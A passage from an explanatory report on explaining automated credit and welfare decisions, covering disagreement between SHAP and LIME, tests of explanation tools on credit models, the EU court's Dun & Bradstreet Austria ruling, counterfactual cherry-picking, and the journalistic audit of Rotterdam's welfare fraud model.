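| Uses district | Realistic | −15 | −15 | −20 |

Using realistic combinations of inputs attributes part of the refusal to district income, even in a model that never uses it, and makes debt the main reason. Drawing each input independently correctly distinguishes the two lenders, but the result depends on how the model scores people who do not exist, and a provider can exploit this to hide what a model does. If district income stood in for ethnicity, an applicant might be told that district income was a reason by a lender that ignored it, or learn nothing from a notice that grouped district income with another input under "income".

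### Disagreement between tools

Bordt and colleagues found that tools can disagree about which input matters most. Tools can also disagree about whether an input counted for or against someone. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, show four tools' explanations of one neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. SHAP scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME, another widely used tool, scored it as evidence for diabetes. A similar conflict in a credit notice would leave the applicant unsure whether to raise or lower the disputed input.

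*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied how common such conflicts are. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had run into them at work. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets, one of which was about credit, and found frequent disagreement. They used several measures because explanations can disagree in different ways. Feature agreement is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. In the lending example, the explanations from the two reference groups have a feature agreement of 100% for the top two inputs and a rank agreement of zero.

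If explainability tools give different reasons for the same refused loan, that alone doesn't show that any of them is wrong, but the lender has no standard procedure for choosing between them.

### What a Shapley value cannot tell an applicant

An applicant may read "income" as advice that a higher income would help. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, published in its final form in 2024, concerns this kind of reading. It rests on four assumptions:

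- The values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference group's average. Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs, a property called linearity.
- The model could be any of a rich class, such as neural networks, which can bend differently in different places.
- The question is about how the model responds to changes close to this applicant's actual facts.

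A model with income as its only input shows the difficulty. Completeness makes the value of income equal to the applicant's score minus the reference score. In this example, the applicant earns $40,000 and everyone in the reference group earns $50,000. If the model's score is 60 for incomes up to $45,000 and 90 above that, income gets a value of −30, although a $1,000 raise would not change the applicant's score. If the score is instead 90 at $40,000, rises by 3 points per $1,000 up to $42,000, and then gradually returns to 90 at $50,000, income gets a value of zero, although the same raise would add 3 points. The value depends only on the scores at the two incomes, and a flexible model's scores can vary almost arbitrarily between them.

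The theorem does not apply to a lender known to use a straight-line score like the one in the worked example, where an extra thousand dollars of income adds 3 points to any applicant's score. Lenders can also restrict a more flexible model so that its score never falls as income rises. That restriction rules out the second model above but not the first. Even where the theorem applies, Shapley values still correctly describe how the applicant's score compares with the reference group's. Whether such a comparison counts as a "principal reason" is a legal question, and the commentary's acceptance of comparisons with averages suggests that it can.

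### Tests of tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, and researchers from Stanford tested how explanation tools perform on models like those lenders use. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies and a set of open-source tools. The team trained four credit models on records from a national credit bureau from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression, the traditional kind of scoring model, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

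The true reasons for the refusals were unknown, so the researchers tested whether the reasons given by the tools met conditions that true reasons should meet. They checked whether the model also tended to refuse other applicants who resembled a refused applicant on the inputs a tool had named. They also changed the named inputs in the applicant's favor and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they did the same with inputs chosen at random and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

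Some tools passed because changing the inputs they named lowered the predicted risk by more than changing random or correlated inputs did. Other tools named inputs that did no better than the correlated ones, or even the random ones. A lender using one of these could send notices with specific, plausible reasons that had no more to do with its model than reasons chosen at random.

Tools that did badly on the complex models also did badly on the simple ones, but the gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models. Blattner and colleagues also found that the better tools mostly agreed once the researchers allowed for correlated inputs and grouped related ones. With a logistic regression, the reason for a refusal might be late mortgage payments, but a complex model had separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, so two tools could attribute the same refusal to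 different inputs. This suggests that some of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured is less serious than it looks, at least for tools that pass other tests.

The comparison with random inputs is a real test, because a tool that produced noise would probably fail it. Passing shows that the named inputs matter more than others, but not that they were the most important ones, and Blattner and colleagues say they could not determine whether they were. They also could not test the step from inputs to printed reasons, because the credit bureau had required them to mask the descriptions of some inputs.

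In a separate test on discrimination, some tools correctly identified inputs that accounted for much of the difference in outcomes between groups. But when the researchers dropped a few of these inputs, as companies had recommended, the models became less accurate and not significantly fairer. A lender can therefore have a correct explanation of a disparity without knowing how to reduce it. Automated methods that searched for fairer models from the start did better than dropping inputs.

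### Models that predict alike

The two lenders' models in the district example belong to what statisticians call a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions in different ways. The set is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Comparing their accuracy does not distinguish these models, but explanations might. A lender with several equally accurate models could use explanations to choose one that does not rely on sex or ethnicity.

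Rawal and colleagues examined the usual ways of grading explanations. Some grades compare an explanation with one assumed to be correct, which for a linear model is often the model's own weights. Rawal and colleagues point out that a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 can make similar predictions, and that several standard grades give a high score to the same explanation for both because they consider only the order and signs of the weights. Other grades are computed by changing the inputs named in an explanation and measuring how far the output moves. These grades can depend on how the model handles unrealistic inputs.

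Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the inputs listed in an explanation predict the model's decisions on real people. If an explanation ranks sex as the most important input for an applicant, AXE finds the applicants most similar to that person on sex alone and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about that person. The score is the share of correct predictions.

The researchers tested AXE on ten models that decided by sex or race but caused SHAP or LIME to name a harmless input. Two of the models used German Credit, a standard lending dataset, and favored men. For the one designed to fool LIME, AXE scored the true explanation, sex, at 1.00 and the false one at 0.68. One of the older measures scored the false explanation higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.03 for the true one. Across the ten models, the two older measures scored a false explanation higher in half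 of their 20 comparisons, and AXE never did.

These conditions were favorable for AXE because each model based its decisions entirely on one protected characteristic, so that characteristic alone could predict them almost perfectly. A model that used sex as a minor factor among hundreds would be a harder test. AXE also uses only the model's decisions about people in the dataset. The two lenders in the district example make identical decisions about all real applicants, so AXE would give any explanation the same grade for both. An examiner who wanted to know which lender uses district income would have to submit an application with a different district but the same applicant income. The difference between the lenders could matter once neighborhoods change and the two incomes no longer match.

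### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly instead of black boxes. Such models include short lists of rules and scores that add up a few readable parts. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly is wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

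Rudin argues that readable models are often almost as accurate as black boxes when the data come in neat tables with meaningful columns, as most credit data do. This is her reply to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. The Rashomon set, the group of models with about equal accuracy on a dataset, supports her argument because a very large set is likely to include at least one simple model. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require organizations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

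Rudin's best-known example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score. FICO supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each, and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University instead submitted a readable model. It sorts the facts into ten groups, computes a risk score for each group, and combines the scores into one. The team found it about as accurate as the best black boxes they could build, and FICO gave them a special award.

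The FICO example shows that credit scoring doesn't always need a black box. It is weaker evidence about lenders' current models, since 23 facts prepared by FICO are much easier to handle than the hundreds of inputs in FinRegLab's larger models. FinRegLab's results also partly support lenders who use complex models, because the better explanation tools still worked on them. But the study did not compare explaining a complex model with using a readable one instead.

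Another reply is that readability depends on the reader. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured how well people could predict a model's output and identify its most important input. They found that supposedly readable models were not always easier to understand than black boxes.

Even a model as readable as the worked example's 3 × income − 4 × debt produces two different main reasons, depending on the reference group. But anyone who has the formula can see this at once, compute both reasons, and work out what would change the decision. Most of the benefit to applicants would therefore depend on lenders disclosing the formula, which Regulation B does not require.

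### What each party can learn from the reasons

The reasons for a refusal show an applicant which of the lender's records about her to check for mistakes. If a report from a credit bureau or similar company contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name that company (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct errors.

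The applicant doesn't learn what debt or income would have been enough. If the pass mark in the example were 80, she would pass with a debt of 10 instead of 20, or with an income of about 53 instead of 40, but neither version of the main reason includes those figures. She also can't rule out discrimination. PYMNTS also reports a Federal Reserve warning that records of rent and employment can act as proxies in unfair lending, and "employment history" looks like an ordinary reason to an applicant.

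The lender can learn much more by repeating the calculation with another reference group, comparing the tool with random inputs as FinRegLab did, and resubmitting the application with the stated reason removed. A lender that bought its model may find this harder because vendors may withhold the code, data or methods, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A lender that does none of these checks has no evidence for the listed reasons beyond the software's output.

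A bank examiner can ask for the results of such tests, but has less written guidance to cite than before. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk. The new version mentions "interpretability measures" as one possible way to check that a model is sound. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act on violations of the law. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (OCC, 2026).

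In November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged, acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain, and sets no enforceable standards. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that it does not address the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every such refusal and independent audits of lending models. Applicants already have a right to reasons, so the audits would be the bigger change.

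An examiner can tell from a file of notices whether the stated reasons are specific, but not whether they are accurate. To check accuracy, the examiner could have the bank take a sample of refused applications, set the inputs behind each stated reason to the reference group's average, and rescore them. If this raised the scores no more than setting randomly chosen inputs to the group's average did, the stated reasons would probably not be the real ones.

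## Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: what a person can demand to know about a score

In the European Union, the right to an explanation extends beyond credit. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles anyone significantly affected by a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract.

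### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused to give or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic facts about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score.

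That ruling was final, but D&B still told CK nothing new. She asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the council refused on the ground that D&B had done its duty. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what information D&B owed her.

The Vienna court also saw clear signs that D&B had given CK untrue information. The score D&B showed her indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

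### What the expert wanted D&B to hand over

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that D&B should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

So that CK could check this information, the expert added a list of scores that D&B had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

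Some invented numbers show why the list matters. Suppose D&B rates three facts about each person from 0 to 100, and CK's ratings are 90, 90 and 30. Equal weighting would give her a score of 70, but D&B's actual rule gives the third fact 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each. Her real score is therefore 42, below the 50 the phone company requires. If D&B sends her the three ratings and the equal-weighting formula, she can calculate 70 and find no mistake. If she also has other people's ratings and real scores, she will soon find people whose score is not the average of their ratings.

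This comparison would probably fail if D&B's account were false, so it counts as verification, unlike repeating D&B's own arithmetic. D&B would still compile the list, but to hide a false formula it would have to invent a year of consistent scores, and the phone company and other customers would have some of the real ones.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much D&B had to disclose, and whether it had to be enough for CK to check that the information was accurate. It worried that the right to this information would be useless if companies could give false information undetected. It also asked what should happen when the information included trade secrets or other people's data.

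### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of their data the system used. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated.

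The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. If the Vienna court found that D&B's actual assessment differed from the score it had shown her, D&B also had to explain why.

A false explanation fails this standard because it does not describe what D&B "actually applied". But the Court did not say that the explanation must contain enough for the recipient to check it. CK therefore has no automatic right to the expert's list of other people's scores. The Court's emphasis on clarity also favours a short explanation in plain language, which suits CK, but an expert checking that explanation would want the formula and the records.

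The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that considers the information to contain trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court could use this material to check a company's explanation for itself. The answer covers only the weighing of interests. But an authority that has the formula and CK's data to decide what she may see can also recalculate her score. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work.

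### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, set out in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

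Annex III of the EU AI Act includes AI for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu, notes that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, which may know little about how a score it bought was produced.

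Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, when most of the Act took effect. A few days earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus had postponed many of the other rules on high-risk systems. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties of the companies that build and use them, now start on December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

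The amendment published on EUR-Lex does not change Article 86 or the date it takes effect. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not yet apply, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Under the amendment, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A lender that kept its current scoring system unchanged might therefore not owe an explanation under Article 86 for years. For now, someone in CK's position has a much firmer basis in the GDPR for demanding an explanation.

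### Bordt and colleagues' argument, tested on CK's case

Three years before the judgment, Bordt and colleagues had argued that post-hoc explanations cannot do what European law wants from them when the two sides are opponents. Their argument has four steps:

1. The provider and the recipient have opposed interests.
2. Many different explanations fit the same decision.
3. The provider chooses among them, through its choice of tool, settings, model and comparison data.
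4. The recipient cannot tell whether the provider chose an explanation because it was informative or because it was convenient.

CK and D&B had opposed interests, since they were in dispute for years over what she could see. D&B may have wanted to protect its formula from competitors rather than hide something about CK, but either way it gained by telling her less.

There is good experimental evidence that many explanations can fit one decision by a complicated model. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on the German Credit data, which contain 20 facts about each borrower, and found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. In another test, two models that predict the progress of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. They also trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another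 on random labels, and found it hard to distinguish the two by their SHAP explanations.

This applies less well to CK if D&B's rule was a simple weighted sum, because there is then only one formula, which D&B either disclosed or did not. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to models that people can read directly, though they knew of no research testing this between parties with opposing interests. But the Court's suggestion of explaining how different personal data would have changed the result still leaves a choice of explanations, because even a simple formula has many counterfactuals.

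Bordt and colleagues had in mind a choice among explanations that are all defensible. The Vienna court suspected D&B of something cruder, describing a calculation other than the one behind the refusal. The Court's requirement to explain what D&B "actually applied" rules that out, but it does not determine which of several true explanations D&B must give.

CK noticed that something was wrong only because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. If D&B had shown her a low score and the same words about equal weighting, she would have had no reason to be suspicious. An applicant usually cannot detect a false explanation that agrees with the decision.

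A court or authority can check a score better than the person scored can, because it can obtain the formula and the data. Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners who can submit cases to a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model themselves, for example by comparing how it treats men and women. Even with the source code and training data, examiners could not tell which of several plausible explanations was correct.

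That is good advice for a regulator investigating discrimination, but the Vienna court had to decide whether D&B had told CK the truth about her score, so it could not ignore what D&B had said. It could apply the rule D&B described to CK's data and compare the result with the assessment behind the refusal. The last step of the argument therefore holds for CK but not for a court with access to the formula and records, although the court would be relying on them to verify the explanation.

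### How to compute a counterfactual

The Court's suggestion to CK's judges closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. To compute one, software looks for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but whom the model would accept:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept

Here f is the model's decision and d is a measure of how different two applicants are.

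The answer depends on how d measures distance. The lender from the previous section calculates a score as 3 × income − 4 × debt, in thousands of dollars, and the pass mark is 80. The applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, so she scores 40. If d counts only how many facts change, a debt of 10 ties with an income of about 53.3. If d adds up the changes in dollars, a debt of 10 is closer, because it takes a change of $10,000 instead of about $13,300. If d is the straight-line distance on a graph of income against debt, the nearest acceptable applicant has an income of 44.8 and a debt of 13.6.

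All of these statements are true, and anyone who can query the model can confirm them, which is the main advantage of counterfactuals over feature attributions.

But a single counterfactual reveals little about the procedure. If D&B told CK that she would have passed with a different address, this could be true whether the procedure weighted all facts equally, relied almost entirely on address, or followed one of many other rules. It is hard to see how one such statement could describe the "principles actually applied". The Court referred to the extent to which changes in the data would have altered the result, which better fits a set of counterfactuals covering each fact D&B used.

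### Cherry-picking among true statements

Hinns and colleagues, whose example of Bob and Alice appeared in the opening section, formally defined this kind of selection. A provider first has to specify its procedure, which consists of the models it considers, its methods for generating counterfactuals, and a rule for ranking the results, including how to break ties. The procedure produces a set of candidate explanations for each person. The provider is cherry-picking if it gives the person one of these explanations when another ranks higher.

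The definition concerns the ranking rule the provider really had, but an auditor sees only the rule the provider states. Hinns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros in a temporary job and was refused a loan. Any one of five changes to her application would have got her the loan. The last column shows distance after all the facts are put on a common scale.

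| She would have got the loan with | Facts changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income 28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income 30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Income 26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income 35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Income 30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the rule is to change the fewest facts, the lender must give her the first explanation, which reveals that gender matters. A lender that wants to avoid revealing this can look at all five explanations and then announce that it ranks them by distance. That rule puts the third explanation first, and the third does not mention gender. Ranking by distance is a respectable rule, and nothing in the letter shows that the lender adopted it after seeing the results.

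Hinns and colleagues then studied how much an auditor could detect at three levels of access. They used census data, a random forest (a common type of model), and DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals. As before, their cheating provider avoided explanations that changed sensitive facts such as sex.

Whether an auditor with full access to Bob's stated procedure succeeded depended on the rule Bob claimed to follow. When he claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor repeated his procedure on ten people and found explanations that were not the best available. When he claimed to change the fewest facts, as in the version described in the opening section, checking the same ten people revealed nothing because many explanations tied and he could choose freely among them.

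An auditor with partial access may know the method but not the random seed, the number that determines where a random search starts. The researchers ran the search with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, each time with and without the ban on sensitive facts, and averaged every run over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the explanations under the ban changed fewer facts than the unrestricted ones. This can happen by chance because DiCE stops at the first change that works, and banning some facts can lead it to a shorter explanation. In those cases, an auditor looking for suspiciously poor explanations would have cleared the cheating provider. Switching between versions of DiCE affected the results even more than changing the seed.

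Cherry-picking is nearly impossible to detect from the explanations alone. If the provider says nothing about its model or method, any letter is consistent with some model and some method, so no letter can prove cherry-picking. Detection can be possible if the provider has said that its model is simple, such as a linear one. Suppose applicants pool their letters and find that one gender needs an income above 50,000 euros to be accepted and the other needs an income below it. No linear model of income and gender can produce that pattern, so the provider's account must be false or incomplete.

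Selection is also not the only risk, since, as earlier sections noted, models that discriminate have received harmless-looking explanations from standard tools.

### Limiting the provider's choice

Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the method in advance. Regulators in a field such as banking would agree on the types of model, the way to generate counterfactuals and the ranking rule, and providers would use seeds set by policy. A lender could then no longer change its ranking rule after seeing the results, and an auditor who repeated the procedure would know what to expect. A harmless explanation would be better evidence because a discriminating lender would find it harder to produce one. But the lender would still choose its own model, and Bordt and colleagues showed that this choice also affects the explanations. In their German Credit test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that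 worked for one model also worked for another.

Another reply is to let a trusted authority see what the applicant cannot, as the Court of Justice of the European Union now requires when a company claims secrecy. This allows a real check without publishing the formula, but only if the authority carries it out. Vienna's council, which had to enforce a final judgment against D&B, accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate. Bordt and colleagues add that examining a system built by a large team would take considerable staff and resources, even with all of its code and data.

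A third approach replaces some of that trust with cryptography. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) developed it in *ExpProof*, partly in response to Bordt and colleagues. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the model but no longer matches if the provider changes it.
2. The provider sends each applicant a decision and an explanation from a version of LIME. LIME scores imaginary applicants similar to the real one and fits a simple formula to the results.
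3. The provider adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.
4. The applicant's software checks that the explanation really came from applying the stated method to the committed model.

If a provider in such a scheme invented an explanation, or computed it from a more innocent-looking model than the one it committed to, the proof would almost certainly fail. An applicant can therefore verify, without seeing the committed model, that the explanation came from it.

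The proof does not show that LIME's simple formula matches the model well, that the model is fair, or that the personal data were correct. A provider could also try many models and settings before committing to the combination with the most harmless explanations. In CK's case, a proof attached to the very good score would have been of little use if the refusal came from a different calculation. She would have needed a proof for the assessment the phone company used.

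### Explanations as a means to contest a decision

The Court said the right is mainly meant to enable people to express their view and contest the decision. An explanation may help them do this even if it verifies nothing. Bordt and colleagues report that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that explanations should help people understand, contest and alter decisions, and that counterfactuals could do this.

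CK's case gives this view some support. She could never verify the claim about equal weighting, but D&B had put a score and a rule on record, and the conflict between that score and the refusal helped persuade the Vienna court that something was wrong. A false explanation can therefore help the person who receives it if it is specific enough to contradict something they already know, so a vaguer explanation would have been safer for D&B.

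In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen object that post-hoc tools produce a rationale after the decision, often from a second, simpler model, rather than the actual reason for it. They argue that such explanations often can't help people plan, reveal the real grounds of a decision, or justify blaming anyone for it. An applicant might disprove the stated reason and find that the decision stands, because the model never relied on that reason. Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read directly, and openly accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

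Their objection applies most clearly to tools such as LIME that approximate a model. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the provider has confirmed on the model itself, because that is a true statement about what the model would have decided. Such a counterfactual can also be good advice. In Hinns and colleagues' example, Alice got a raise, applied again two years later and received her loan, as Bob's explanation had implied. But the explanation had given her no reason to contest the first refusal as sex discrimination, and contesting it might have got her the loan two years earlier.

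## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model: what outsiders learned from the model itself

CK had to rely on a court to find out how D&B had scored her. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the city's scoring model and ran it themselves.

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a machine learning model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to score each of them from 0 to 1 on the risk that they were breaking the benefit rules. Officials typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their analysis of the model in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports described the methods in detail, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reproduces WIRED's article.

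### What the city had claimed

Accenture promised in 2017 that the system would lead to "unbiased citizen outcomes". In 2021 the city councillor Richard Moti said there was "no bias in both the input and output".

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's independent auditor, warned in its April 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. It also found that nobody could trace which ethical choices the city had made, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

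Members of parliament asked the national government about the report. The government passed on the city's defense in its reply, which appears in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). The city said its internal auditors had found that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. It also said the inputs contained no protected characteristics "such as nationality".

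### How the reporters got the model

Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only city to share its code. It also supplied the list of inputs with their relative importance, its performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists.

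That was enough for a partial audit of data quality and accuracy, which Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes. But the reporters could not calculate anyone's score without the trained model. After long negotiations, and facing a possible court case, the city released the model file in autumn 2022.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but sent a web page of bar charts showing how each input was distributed. The page's source code contained the individual records behind the charts. They covered 12,707 people and included no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said "this should not have happened" and asked Lighthouse to delete the records. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, Lighthouse decided to use them for the analysis and delete them after publication.

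### 500 decision trees and 315 inputs

The model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. Each of Rotterdam's 500 trees applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether they are a woman, and the results determine a number. The software builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To calculate a person's risk score, it adds up their 500 numbers and rescales the total.

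Such a model is hard to summarize, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one tree splits first on gender. For women, it adds 0.04 to the total if they have children and 0.01 if they don't. For men, it adds 0.03 if their Dutch is poor and subtracts 0.02 if it is fluent. Changing the gender of a father who speaks fluent Dutch then raises the total by 0.06, but the same change for a childless man with poor Dutch lowers it by 0.02, so no single importance score for gender can describe both effects.

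The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, marital status, neighborhood and the length of a person's last relationship. About 20 concerned language, and 54 came from caseworkers' subjective judgments. A comment field counted as 1 if a caseworker had written anything in it and 0 if not, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results".

The model's inputs included gender and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law protects. They did not include ethnicity or place of birth. The list of inputs was therefore enough to refute the statement that the model used no protected characteristics, but the reporters had to run the model to find out how much gender and marital status mattered.

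### Changing one characteristic at a time

Lighthouse first compared groups as they appeared in the data. Two groups have statistical parity if the model marks the same share of each as high risk:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

A gap may arise because the groups also differ in other ways, such as age. The second test therefore held everything else fixed:

1. Make two copies of the 12,707 records.
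2. Set everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Run both copies through the model.
4. Compare the scores, and count how many people in each copy pass the high-risk threshold, the score that marks the top 10% of the original records.

Some inputs had to change together, since a person cannot be recorded as both childless and having two children. Lighthouse found more than 130 rules linking inputs in this way in the city's code and data. The two tests could give considerably different results.

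| Characteristic | Groups as they were | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.7 times their proportionate share of the high-risk group | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Has not passed the Dutch requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Parents were heavily over-represented mainly because of other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. Both figures are accurate, so a city could play down the problem by quoting the 1.09 while a critic quoted the 1.7. For women, the raw comparison understated the effect of gender because other differences between men and women partly offset it.

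Age had the largest effect on the risk score. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When Lighthouse changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch.

The gender test directly checked whether the model used gender, because a model that ignored it would have given both copies identical scores. The finding on ethnicity requires a further inference, since the data did not record ethnicity. Lighthouse used language as a proxy, along with national figures showing that 51% of people receiving municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background. The city refused to provide its own breakdown. The language result matters legally even without data on ethnicity, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it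 indirect discrimination to select people as high risk based on their language.

### Sara and Yusef

To show how characteristics combine, the reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and gradually turned him into either Sara, an invented single mother with money problems, or Yusef, an invented migrant from Iraq. On the list of risk scores, a higher position number means a higher score, and the top 10% starts at position 27,000.

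| Profile | Change | Places moved | Position out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical man | None | – | 16,815 |
| Sara | Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| | Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| | Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| | Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| Yusef | Migrant who speaks Arabic, not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| | Shares a flat in a mostly migrant area | 5,245 | 25,456 |
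| | Caseworker doubts he will find a job | 3,290 | 28,746 |

The reporters did not have the city's real list, so they simulated 30,000 scores on a bell curve, using the average and spread the city had given them, and placed the profiles among them. Scores on such a curve bunch in the middle, where a small change moves a person past many others. Changing the man's sex to female moves him more than twice as many places as adding trouble paying bills. But on a bell curve, the trouble paying bills would raise his score slightly more, by about 0.48 standard deviations compared with 0.41. The size of each step may also depend on the order of the changes, as with Shapley values.

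Lighthouse also gave everyone in the data the combined traits of a migrant mother. More than 26% of them then scored above the high-risk threshold, over five times as many as when everyone was given the traits of a single Dutch man. Some of the altered records may have contained combinations of traits that would never occur in practice.

### Rotterdam's response

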